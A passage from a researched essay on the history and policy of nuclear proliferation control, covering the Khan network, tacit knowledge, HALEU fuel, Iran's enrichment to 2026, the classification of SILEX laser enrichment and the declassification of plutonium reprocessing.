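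American analysts doubted they had solved the problem. A chemist at Oak Ridge wrote in 1961 that the chances of finding a secret centrifuge plant were "very poor". In 1967 a government task force supported the restrictions but could not rule out a country making significant progress from unclassified information. By then only a few hundred Americans held clearances for centrifuge work, compared with about half a million for nuclear weapons information.

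### How Khan took the designs and sold them

The European circle was harder to keep small, because Europe was turning the centrifuge into a business. NEI Magazine's *Tracking the technology* recounts that British, Dutch and German partners founded the enrichment company Urenco in 1971. A commercial plant needs suppliers who can work from its drawings. Khan worked for a Dutch engineering subcontractor to the Dutch partner, and in 1974 he helped translate German technical documents. He went home to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and a knowledge of which European companies made the parts.

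Pakistan could not build a plant from the designs alone. Burr stresses that it also had other sources of information, and that Khan and his associates needed secret purchasing networks to get dual-use equipment. Khan's experience in the Netherlands saved his team a lot of searching, but the work still took years and depended on imports that European export controls failed to stop. Pakistan was making highly enriched uranium by the first half of the 1980s.

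Khan then began using his purchasing network to sell centrifuge technology. Iran received designs and equipment in the 1980s and 1990s, though the first deliveries were apparently of poor quality. The technology also reached North Korea. Libya, the most ambitious customer, ordered enough parts for a large plant. Middlemen in Dubai and workshops in several countries filled the orders, often one component at a time. A Malaysian company that made thousands of parts for Libya said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry.

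In October 2003 American and allied authorities intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The government pardoned him and kept him under house arrest for several years.

### Whether secrecy and export controls work

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls can reach. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that he and his colleagues studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran. He says technology was a real barrier in the 1950s, but that this barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing caught up.

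Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year, perhaps for as little as $20 million. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimate was about $200 million, a large difference even though it covered a whole weapons programme.

Kemp argues that governments should focus less on controlling technology and more on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, such as security threats and status. Most countries that have developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, have not built a bomb.

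In *Botching the Bomb*, a 2012 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans calculated that successful weapons projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, while those begun later took about 17, although the technology had become easier to get. He blames the slowdown on leaders who interfere with their scientists, demand quick results and reward loyalty over competence, an argument he develops in his book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012). Alexander Montgomery, another political scientist, goes further in *Stop Helping Me* (2013), arguing that foreign assistance can slow a badly run programme because it tempts managers to buy equipment before their engineers understand it.

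Libya fits this account well. Khan's network supplied it with complete centrifuges, parts for many more, and documents on weapon design. Libyan engineers tested some of the machines but, as far as inspectors could establish, never enriched uranium with them. Libya is imperfect evidence, though, because the network had not delivered some essential parts when the programme ended.

The controls that Kemp thinks are failing may have caused some of the delay in Hymans's averages that Hymans attributes to bad management. Programmes begun after 1970 faced the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspections and export controls, and had to work in secret. Secrecy probably made them slower as well as more expensive.

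Kemp and his critics agree on more than their titles suggest. He told MIT News that a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own institutions. He added that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. According to Burr, Kemp also argues that Iran would have done better with a simpler type of machine than with the more advanced designs it got from Khan, which is close to Montgomery's point that help can be unhelpful. They disagree mainly over how many future proliferators will be as badly organized as Libya, with Kemp expecting only a few.

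### Tacit knowledge, tested on the centrifuge

An older dispute about skill underlies this one. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* applies the distinction to the question of where new nuclear states found their workforce.

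In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers, who said their work depended on judgement that took years to learn. They also found that the Soviet Union and Britain each needed years of their own work, even though Soviet scientists had detailed intelligence from inside the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked in it. They concluded that each new programme has to partly reinvent the weapon, and that the ability to build weapons could fade if designers stopped working and trained no successors, even if the documents survived. They acknowledged that better commercial equipment, and knowing that a weapon can be built, make reinvention easier.

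Their argument was about weapon design, but the centrifuge is a good test of it because centrifuge skills spread in such different ways. Zippe rebuilt the machine without any documents, which fits their view that the crucial knowledge is in people. It also means that a single person can carry that knowledge across a border, as Zippe did, and Part 810's broad definition of assistance has to cover this kind of transfer.

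Brazil had bought centrifuges, and in 1960 Senator Gore asked whether it was really incapable of reproducing them. Charles Marshall, the commission's director of classification, said it was, and blamed a "lack of knowledge". He was right at the time, but the lack of knowledge only delayed Brazil. Its navy had developed its own centrifuges by the 1980s, a generation later.

Pakistan had Khan's documents, his experience and a determined organization, and it succeeded within about a decade. Iran began buying from the network in 1987 and announced its first reactor-grade uranium in 2006. A lack of tacit knowledge may explain part of those 19 years, but the poor quality of the early deliveries and Iran's suspensions of work during negotiations with European governments also contributed.

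These cases support MacKenzie and Spinardi's main point that drawings, and even finished machines, are not enough. They give less support to the idea that missing skill is a lasting barrier. An organization that lets its engineers experiment and fail can develop the skill itself, as the independent programmes Kemp describes did. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis lists physicists, fissile material and institutions able to manage a large construction project among the things a state needs for a bomb. Libya could buy nearly everything on his list except those institutions.

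Classification and export controls therefore work best against governments that cannot learn for themselves, and mainly delay the rest. An experienced adviser can shorten that delay. Whether an AI model could do the same needs to be tested experimentally, since the history of the centrifuge includes no AI advisers.

### Fuel enriched to just under 20 percent

Many new reactor designs would use high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5 and 20 percent, more than most of today's power stations need. HALEU allows smaller reactors that go longer between refuellings, but it also leaves far less enrichment work for a weapons programme. By the calculation above, about 31 percent of the separative work remains at 4.5 percent enrichment, and only about 10 percent remains at 20 percent. IAEA inspectors nevertheless put both materials in the same category.

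In 2024 Kemp, Edwin Lyman and three colleagues published a stronger objection in *Science*. *The Weapons Potential of High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* argued that a state could make a practical weapon from uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, without enriching it further, and that some planned reactors would hold enough for one. They wanted the US government to review the risk and suggested lowering the enrichment limit to around 10 to 12 percent.

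Supporters of the new reactors reply that such a weapon would be too large and unwieldy to attract any serious programme, and that a lower enrichment limit would rule out some of the most promising designs. They can also point out that the United States has spent decades persuading research reactor operators around the world to replace highly enriched fuel with fuel enriched to just below 20 percent, which nonproliferation experts count as a success. That fuel reduces the risk at a research reactor that used to run on weapons-grade uranium, but increases it at a power company.

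Outsiders cannot determine whether the weapon would be practical, because the necessary calculations are secret. The argument about extra enrichment does not depend on secret information, and it is enough to justify tighter security for the new fuel than for ordinary fuel. It does not show that 20 percent is the wrong legal limit, because the remaining enrichment work falls gradually as the fuel's enrichment rises, with no natural cutoff in the formula.

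### Iran's enrichment in 2026

Iran enriched uranium to 20 percent in 2010, saying it needed fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, a civilian reactor that runs on uranium enriched to that level. It went on to 60 percent in 2021. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, the country held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, 184.1 kg at up to 20 percent and about 6,000 kg at up to 5 percent. The 60 percent stock would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to an IAEA yardstick cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

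The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials have said enrichment has stopped because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, but inspectors cannot confirm this because they have not been back to any of the bombed sites. Since February 2021, the IAEA has also lacked access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, so it does not know how many machines the country has.

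Iran also has a fourth plant, at Isfahan, that inspectors have never seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex where the agency thinks Iran also keeps much of its most highly enriched uranium.

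The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) judged that the new war had not fundamentally changed the state of the nuclear programme, which it said "cannot be bombed away". Iran's engineers have spent some two decades building and running centrifuges, and that experience is much harder to destroy than a cascade.

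In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum meant to end the war and start 60 days of nuclear talks. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that, according to American officials, it required Iran at minimum to dilute its enriched uranium. The deadline of 17 August passed without a deal. The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports that in November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" the inspectors. Iran answered that nobody could guarantee its attackers would not use the inspectors' findings to choose new targets.

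Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said on 5 December that talks could resume if Washington was serious. Washington wants Iran to give up its uranium enriched to 60 percent, but the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has repeated that it will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

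## Laser enrichment and the classification of a private invention

Centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by their slight difference in mass, whereas lasers can separate them by the light they absorb. Each isotope absorbs slightly different wavelengths, so engineers can tune a laser to excite uranium-235 and leave uranium-238 mostly unaffected. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) explains that the excitation changes how the uranium-235 behaves, which lets a plant separate it from the rest. If each pass separated more than a centrifuge does, a laser plant would need fewer stages and could take up less space and use less power.

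By 2010 more than 20 countries had tried laser enrichment without much success, according to Slakey and Cohen, two American academics who wanted to stop the technology. The US government's own programme, which worked on uranium atoms, ended in 1999, and the project that survived was private. The government programme ended mainly because its lasers were too expensive and complex, according to Raizen and Slakey's *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, a debate between two physicists.

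### How a private process became secret

SILEX, short for separation of isotopes by laser excitation, works on a uranium compound in gas form. The Australian company Silex Systems developed it in 1992, and the American enrichment company USEC funded early research, according to Innovation Toronto. To bring the process to the United States, the two governments made an agreement that let them share Restricted Data about it. Several US agencies, led by the State Department, first assessed the proliferation risk in 1999, as the NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) recounts. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

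Slakey later quoted a multi-agency assessment of SILEX, apparently the same one. According to the assessment, a laser plant "might be easier to build without detection", and SILEX would probably renew interest in laser enrichment, both in countries with peaceful aims and in those looking for an easier way to make weapons material. The governments went ahead despite these concerns.

In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced that it had classified parts of the laser enrichment process as Restricted Data. It did so under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers all data on the subjects it lists, no matter who holds the data. The executive order that governs most government secrets would not have allowed this, because it covers only information the government owns, produces or controls. According to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), if a private citizen sketched a nuclear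 weapon on a napkin, the government could in theory seize the napkin.

Steven Aftergood, who wrote the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, called this a highly unusual infringement of free speech. No court had ruled on whether it was constitutional. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the information came out elsewhere before an appeals court ruled. SILEX did not lead to a ruling either, because its owners did not contest the classification. They had little reason to, since secrecy also hides the details from competitors.

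Criticism from public interest groups had already led to some limits. Since 1998 only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify private information, and the department must publish a notice when they do. The SILEX notice was the first, but other private work had also become secret. A current and a former head of the department's classification office told Secrecy News of two examples, another laser enrichment method and laser fusion technology that KMS Fusion developed in the early 1970s.

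The current rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Officials presume that basic science and general descriptions of production processes are open, and that details of the critical steps or components are secret. For new information, they also consider whether experts already know it, how much it would help another country make weapons material, and what the public would gain from its release. They may not classify information to restrain competition, or if they have significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

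### The case for stopping it

By 2010 Global Laser Enrichment, a subsidiary of the reactor company GE Hitachi, was developing SILEX and had applied to the NRC for a licence to build a commercial plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. That March the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen urged Congress, in a *Nature* article, to discourage the technology. They also wanted the NRC to examine proliferation risks before granting a licence. They expected this review to deter commercial research on laser enrichment, which they saw as a reason to require it.

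Slakey and Cohen's security argument was that satellites, which can spot an enrichment plant by its size, power supply or heat, might miss a very efficient one. They had no access to the design, so they relied on the developers' public statements. The company had said that a SILEX plant would take up 75 percent less space and use substantially less energy than a centrifuge plant. A SILEX executive had also predicted that the process would be between 1.6 and 16 times as efficient as first-generation centrifuges.

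Slakey and Cohen admitted that they could not verify the efficiency claims. But in 2012 Slakey told a Capitol Hill briefing that SILEX was up to 16 times more efficient than centrifuges, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). That figure was the top of the executive's range, without his qualification that he was comparing SILEX with the earliest centrifuges.

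The economic part of their argument rested on firmer figures. Enrichment made up about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, or roughly $1.8 billion a year in the United States. If SILEX halved that cost and consumers received all the savings, the average household would save 66 cents a month. Generous assumptions about the growth of nuclear power and the demand for enrichment raised this to $1.85. But the developers expected to win at most a quarter of the market in 15 years, which reduced the saving to about 45 cents.

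James Acton, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2016), agreed that consumers would gain little. He added that the most expensive supplier sets the market price of enrichment, so the profit from a cheaper method would go mostly to its owner.

GE Hitachi told reporters that proliferation was not the NRC's business and cited a 2005 decision in which the commission declined to consider it. Slakey and Cohen answered that the 2005 decision relied only on environmental law. The Atomic Energy Act separately requires the NRC to decide whether a licence would be "inimical to the common defense and security".

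The company had also commissioned a review from outside experts but did not release it. *Closely Held Report Discounts Proliferation Risk of Lasers for Making Nuclear Fuel* (Grossman, 2012) reported that the reviewers thought laser enrichment was no more likely to spread than centrifuges and was beyond the technical ability of most states that might want a weapon. Acton complained that three of the review's seven pages were the reviewers' biographies.

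One of the reviewers, Donald Kerr, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, defended the work in Laser Focus World's *Laser-based uranium enrichment plant sparks controversy*. He said the critics were relying on old marketing that may have exaggerated how small a plant could be, but his panel had seen information about the full-scale plant.

### The physicists' petition

In November 2010 Slakey filed a petition with the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society, the physicists' professional association. It asked the NRC to require anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant to include an assessment of the proliferation risks, which was less than he and Cohen had asked for. The assessment might consider whether someone could run such a plant undetected, and whether it needed unusual components that governments could track.

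The NRC heard from 2,389 people and organisations about the petition, most of whom sent identical emails supporting it. It licensed the Wilmington plant on 25 September 2012, before ruling on the petition, which it rejected the following year. The NRC reasoned that a company's assessment would be of little use because companies have no access to intelligence. The government had assessed SILEX before importing it, and existing rules required licensees to guard their material and their secrets.

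In discussing detection, the NRC said the Wilmington plant would occupy nearly 100 acres, have a main building of about 600,000 square feet, and use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant. It would be a third to a half smaller than a comparable centrifuge plant, not 75 percent smaller.

These figures weaken Slakey and Cohen's evidence, but they don't answer Acton's earlier objection that a government that wants a few bombs doesn't need a plant as large as Wilmington's. Khan's plant in Pakistan, with 3,000 centrifuges, was less than a hundredth the size of today's commercial plants. The NRC's figures were for a commercial plant, so they don't show how small a laser plant could be if it only had to supply one bomb a year.

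The NRC also refused to consider whether a successful plant would encourage other countries to try the technology, because this was not a factor in licensing. This is hard to reconcile with its reliance on the 1999 assessment. If Slakey was quoting the same document, the agencies had predicted this effect in it.

The agencies had carried out that assessment only because SILEX came from abroad. An enrichment method invented in the United States would not trigger an assessment, because it would not need an agreement with a foreign government. The NRC was confident that inventors would report such a method and that the Department of Energy would classify whatever was sensitive. The commissioners still told their staff to review the rules periodically for technologies the NRC had not licensed before, according to Bavol (2013), in *Staff Requirements*.

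### Snyder's estimate of a small plant

In *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology*, Ryan Snyder (2016) modelled a laser process that could make enough weapons-grade uranium for at least one bomb a year, and estimated the space, energy and technical skills it would need. All three might be less than for an equivalent centrifuge plant, according to *New Fissile Material Production Challenges* (2016), a summary from the paper's journal, Science & Global Security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* reports an estimate that such a plant could be smaller than a basketball court.

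Snyder did not have the SILEX design, but he thought SILEX might use the technique he modelled. He assumed an ideal arrangement of stages, which a real plant would probably not match. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that a state would still need powerful lasers and highly specialised expertise. It compares the small laser plant with commercial centrifuge plants. This exaggerates the difference, because a centrifuge plant built for one bomb a year would also be small.

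The journal's summary called for a formal public assessment with access to the real design. Without one, outsiders cannot settle the question. Classification rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of anything in the open literature that they suspect is secret, so those who know how closely Snyder's model resembles SILEX can't disclose it.

### The Kentucky plant

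According to *SILEX*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, low uranium prices kept Global Laser Enrichment from building the Wilmington plant. Silex Systems now owns most of the company, and Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, owns the rest. They plan to build in Paducah, Kentucky, where the Department of Energy stores depleted uranium left over from earlier enrichment. Centrifuges cannot recover the remaining uranium-235 from it economically, but the company thinks lasers can.

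The company announced in September 2025 that it had completed a large-scale demonstration. It rates the technology at level 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale and is working towards level 7. Few outsiders have been able to check its claims about energy use.

On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed the Kentucky plant after a 16-month review, two months ahead of schedule. The licence allows up to 6 million separative work units a year, equal to 47 percent of what American reactor operators bought in 2025 (Mercer 2026, *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*). The plant would make reactor fuel enriched to at most 8 percent. Cameco has agreed to buy all of its output (World Nuclear News 2026, *Cameco in offtake agreement for US laser enrichment plant*). The owners have not yet made a final decision to build, but they hope to start production in 2030.

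Much of the demand comes from the effort to replace Russian fuel. The waivers that allow imports of Russian uranium end on 1 January 2028, so the new plant would open about two years too late to prevent a shortage. At full output, though, it would supply almost twice as much enrichment as Russia sold to American customers in 2025.

Slakey and Cohen counted only savings on household bills and left out the value of a secure supply. Including it makes the case for SILEX stronger than it was in 2010. But centrifuges can also replace Russian fuel. The Department of Energy has committed billions of dollars to other companies' enrichment projects, and the French-owned company Orano has applied to build a centrifuge plant in Tennessee. Lasers have the particular advantage that they could use the depleted uranium.

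The Center for Strategic and International Studies has repeated the call for a public proliferation assessment. It also wants the IAEA to develop ways of detecting laser plants, which might look like ordinary industrial buildings and contain equipment with many civilian uses. The United States could help by letting inspectors practise at its own sites. During the dispute over Wilmington, however, the US list of facilities open to the IAEA explicitly excluded Global Laser Enrichment's test areas, according to The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?*.

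### Open physics next to a secret process

Scientists who use lasers on atoms for other purposes can find a new way to separate isotopes without looking for one. Mark Raizen, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, was studying how to control the motion of atoms with light and magnets when he realised that the same methods could separate isotopes using low-power lasers.

Raizen wanted to make isotopes for medicine. One of them, molybdenum-100, could be used to make a common medical imaging agent without the weapons-grade uranium that manufacturers were then using. He thought his method would probably not compete with existing ways of enriching uranium, partly because uranium atoms have a very complex structure.

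Slakey thought the method might well have that potential. In his debate with Raizen, he asked physicists to follow the example of biologists who had paused their research on the airborne spread of avian flu to consider the risks. But a pause could not show whether Raizen's method works on uranium. That would take research, and the results could themselves be Restricted Data.

Anyone in the United States who makes an invention useful for producing special nuclear material must report it to the Department of Energy, unless they have applied for a patent. This applies even if they did not intend to enrich uranium. In a 1972 notice, the government also told "any person" working on isotope separation to contact it once they had demonstrated a process. Under the current rules, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as secret until an official decides otherwise.

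A researcher who has never held a clearance can therefore create secret information by combining published physics. Raizen knew enough to see that his work might be classified, but others may not recognize this about their own. The general presumptions about what is classified are public, but the detailed guides that list which facts are secret go only to people with a need to know.

If an AI model answering a question about laser separation combines public facts into a new detail of a critical step, its answer could also be Restricted Data, because the definition does not depend on who or what produced the information. A physicist can ask the department for guidance before publishing, but a chatbot answers at once, so its developer has to decide in advance which questions it should refuse. The developer can't consult the classification guides when making that decision unless the government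 shares them.

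## Plutonium separation, from open publication to renewed restriction

The United States keeps most enrichment technology secret, but in 1959 it declassified reprocessing, the other main route to weapons material. Government lawyers later concluded that the decision could not be reversed. After India exploded a nuclear device made with reprocessed plutonium in 1974, the United States tried to limit the technology in other ways. In 2025 it began promoting domestic reprocessing again.

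### Ordinary chemistry behind concrete walls

Plutonium and uranium are different elements, unlike the isotopes of uranium, so a plant can dissolve used fuel and separate them from each other and from the fission products with the same kind of chemistry that industry uses to purify other metals. Both weapons programmes and power companies have used the standard process, PUREX.

Radiation from the fission products could kill an unshielded worker, so operators run the process by remote control, and a leak or blockage that would be trivial in another chemical plant can take a long time to fix. At Hanford, the Washington State site that made plutonium for American weapons, workers called the reprocessing buildings "canyons" because of their size, according to Burr's *We can't go on the way we are* (2010). Operators must also prevent an accidental chain reaction in the plutonium they recover.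 Keeping a plant running takes experience beyond the chemical principles a textbook can teach.

### How the process became public

In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada agreed to keep nuclear knowledge secret until there was effective international control, as the French chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt recounted in *When the IAEA was born*. Other countries had not agreed to this and had their own scientists. In 1951 France and India arranged to study a new type of reactor together. Sarkar (2013) argues in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that American secrecy helped bring them together by obstructing research in both countries.

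President Eisenhower changed the policy with Atoms for Peace, a programme of civilian nuclear cooperation that he proposed to the United Nations in December 1953. It led to a scientific conference in Geneva in August 1955, which an American official expected to be "a declassification fair", according to Time's *The Philosophers' Stone*. There 1,428 delegates from 73 nations exchanged more than 1,000 papers, which included much formerly secret information, according to GAO's *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

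France used the conference to publish a method of extracting plutonium from used fuel. Goldschmidt had led plutonium work at the wartime Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt, 1986*, he said he had few scruples about publishing because the Americans had given the laboratory no help in this field. He recalled that the French method was "more or less what they were doing" in the United States and Britain, and that neither government was very happy about its publication.

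The United States government had its own reasons for openness. The historian John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* describes the peaceful atom as an instrument of American foreign policy, meant to win "hearts and minds". Some officials saw the danger early. A secret American memorandum of October 1955, now in the National Security Archive's collection, summarised a draft paper by a colleague of the memorandum's writer. The paper argued that the main security threat from Atoms for Peace would come from the spread of reactors and plutonium separation, not from the nuclear material itself.

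The Atomic Energy Commission declassified reprocessing technology four years after Geneva. According to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1987), the commission expected reprocessing to be an integral part of a large nuclear power industry, noted that substantial information was already public, and judged that commercial development would bring more benefit than continued secrecy. It kept secret only the quantities and specifications of the plutonium made for weapons. Within a year, American officials were trying to make the gas centrifuge secret.

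### Teaching people to use it

Under Atoms for Peace, the commission also gave 87 technical libraries, each with about 60,000 documents, to 62 countries and five international organisations. Its laboratories taught foreign scientists many subjects, including reprocessing. By GAO's count, the three best-known schools, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, enrolled 784 foreigners between 1955 and 1965, of whom 73 were Indian. Across all the government's courses, a few hundred foreigners studied sensitive technologies such as enrichment and reprocessing, using only unclassified material.

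Several former students later led their countries' programmes. Argonne's alumni included a chairman of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission and the general manager of South Africa's uranium enrichment corporation. The government ended the courses in 1965 because universities were offering similar ones, not because it was worried about proliferation.

Two congressional subcommittee chairmen asked GAO how far this training had contributed to the spread of weapons. GAO answered that nobody could estimate this accurately, because it had no way to establish what the students or their governments intended, and the departments no longer tracked former students' careers. Officials objected to judging the old courses by new standards. They said the training had helped the United States meet its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, introduced foreigners to American safety practice and led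 to sales.

University teachers told GAO auditors that their own reprocessing courses posed no risk because the material had long been public. Their reasoning holds only if a course teaches students nothing beyond what they could learn from the published material. GAO cited a Defense Department advisory panel that considered training one of the most effective ways to transfer advanced technology, and students presumably travelled to Illinois to learn more than they could by reading at home.

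### India's plant at Trombay

India built a reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay, beside a research reactor that Canada had supplied. In May 1964 the State Department's intelligence analysts reported that the plant's director expected it to start separating plutonium that month. They suggested that India might have decided to have weapons-grade plutonium available outside safeguards, according to a declassified copy of their report at the National Security Archive. The Hindu reported that the analysts were also suspicious of how often the operators changed the reactor's fuel, though they had no evidence of a weapons programme. Canadian inspectors who visited the reactor in 1968 were worried by its data, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022).

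In May 1974 India exploded a device it described as peaceful. GAO later wrote that the United States had indirectly helped produce the plutonium.

Leonard Weiss, an American nonproliferation specialist, considers it settled that Atoms for Peace accelerated proliferation. An essay published by the Arms Control Association accepts that India, Israel and Pakistan diverted American help to military uses, but calls his verdict incomplete because the programme also produced the IAEA and other parts of the system that now restrains proliferation. Published chemistry and foreign training made India's Trombay plant easier to build, but India could use the plutonium because its agreements with suppliers rested on unenforceable promises of peaceful use.

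India's nuclear test divided the French government. Sarkar recounts that France's atomic energy commission sent its Indian counterpart a telegram of congratulations while the foreign ministry began renegotiating its nuclear contracts with India. India's ambassador in Paris advised his government to accept the stricter terms because France had also agreed to supply a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and he reasoned that lax safeguards for India would mean lax safeguards for Pakistan. France abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978 but did not publicise the decision because it feared a backlash at home.

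### The turn under Ford and Carter

In October 1976 President Gerald Ford said the United States should no longer regard reprocessing "as a necessary and inevitable step in the nuclear fuel cycle", and that it should go ahead only if the world could overcome the proliferation risks. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal support for a large plant under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made American nuclear exports conditional on a US right to approve any reprocessing of the material.

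The American industry was already in trouble, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008). A plant at West Valley, New York, had shut in 1972 and never reopened because it could not meet stricter regulations. General Electric gave up on its plant in Illinois the same year. President Ronald Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but Barnwell's owner still abandoned the project because it had concluded that reprocessing was commercially impracticable.

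Carter hoped that other countries would follow the American example. In 1980 GAO found that many were still expanding their programmes, and complained that his policy had hampered research into safeguards for reprocessing plants. GAO's *Implementation and Impact of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978* (1981) reported that demand for enrichment and reprocessing technology had been lower than expected. Carter's policy may have contributed, but the failures in New York, Illinois and South Carolina suggest that cost would have discouraged many buyers anyway.

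### The argument over a quick, secret plant

On 30 August 1977, less than five months after Carter's announcement, staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory described a concept for a small, simple reprocessing plant in a memorandum. They estimated that a country could build one and start it up in four to six months. If a country could also do this in secret, inspectors might not discover that used fuel was missing until the plutonium was nearly ready.

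The estimate was awkward for Carter's policy, because refusing to sell commercial reprocessing plants would achieve less if any country with a power reactor could quickly build a crude one. It also gave governments reason to doubt that leaving plutonium in used fuel offered as much protection as they had thought. The IAEA's conversion time of one to three months for used fuel assumes that a reprocessing plant already exists, and if Oak Ridge was right, building one would add only months.

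*Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978), a report by Congress's auditing agency, the GAO, found that many countries without nuclear weapons could build a reprocessing plant given enough time, but that experts disagreed widely about how fast. It called construction in four to six months "not highly probable" but "credible under some circumstances".

GAO's auditors found secrecy harder to assess because they had limited access to the relevant information. Government agencies told them that a country would run a substantial risk of detection, but GAO noted that detection methods had limits. It did not think possible secret plants should weigh much in deciding whether to allow reprocessing, because US policy was mainly concerned with the spread of legitimate plants. GAO thought the memorandum did show the importance of deterring countries from diverting used fuel.

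The two sides disagreed about how useful published knowledge was. The Oak Ridge engineers came from a laboratory with decades of experience in plutonium chemistry, so steps that looked simple to them might be hard for a first-time team. But commercial failures like West Valley don't prove the estimate wrong, because a government that wants a few bombs quickly might accept a plant without the safety, reliability and profitability that a power company needs.

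Pakistan's experience gave the sceptics some support. It had a partially built plant when France withdrew, and in 1987 GAO cited Pakistan's apparent inability to finish and run it as evidence that published information was not enough. Energy Department officials and outside experts told the auditors the same. But this was a large plant left unfinished under a contract, not the crash effort that Oak Ridge had in mind. A country that trained its staff in advance would have a much better chance of meeting the Oak Ridge schedule, and most of that preparation could pass as civilian research.

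### What the government could still withhold

By the 1980s some officials wanted to restrict reprocessing information again, but the Energy Department's lawyers held that it could never return to the Restricted Data category, which excludes anything declassified, and that no other kind of classification could apply to it. GAO did not check whether they were right. Even if they were wrong, a new secrecy order could not have removed the information already held in 62 countries' libraries or known to their engineers.

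The department was still adding to the public literature on reprocessing in 1984 and 1985, when it released 258 related reports, articles and presentations. Buyers in China, India, Iraq and Pakistan received its reports by subscription from a government sales office, and more than half of all subscriptions went to foreign customers. The auditors studied 15 of the documents and found that eight could help solve operating problems or improve the technology.

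GAO found that 10 of the 15 documents explained or improved on public facts in ways that Part 810 controls. The rule applied to private companies but not to the Energy Department, which enforced it. The officials who reviewed companies' applications said they saw little possibility that the Secretary would have approved a company's request to send the same documents to Pakistan, India or Iraq.

The department was divided over what to do. Its Office of Nuclear Energy argued that the new papers contained only refinements, that any country could already find enough information to develop the technology, and that controls would come "about 30 years too late". Officials in the defence programmes and general counsel's offices replied that every new reprocessing programme runs into practical problems and benefits from published solutions.

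The second view is more convincing. A paper on a plant's operating faults is of no use to a country with no interest in reprocessing, but it may be more useful to one whose plant doesn't work than all the basic chemistry released at Geneva. The government had lost control of the principle in the 1950s, but it could still decide whether to publish each new improvement.

GAO recommended that the department withhold all its new reprocessing information from general distribution and ask Congress to exempt that information from the Freedom of Information Act. The department already withheld a few documents each year, but it did so because they had trade value, not because they might help a weapons programme. Under existing law, it would have had to give even these to anyone who formally requested them.

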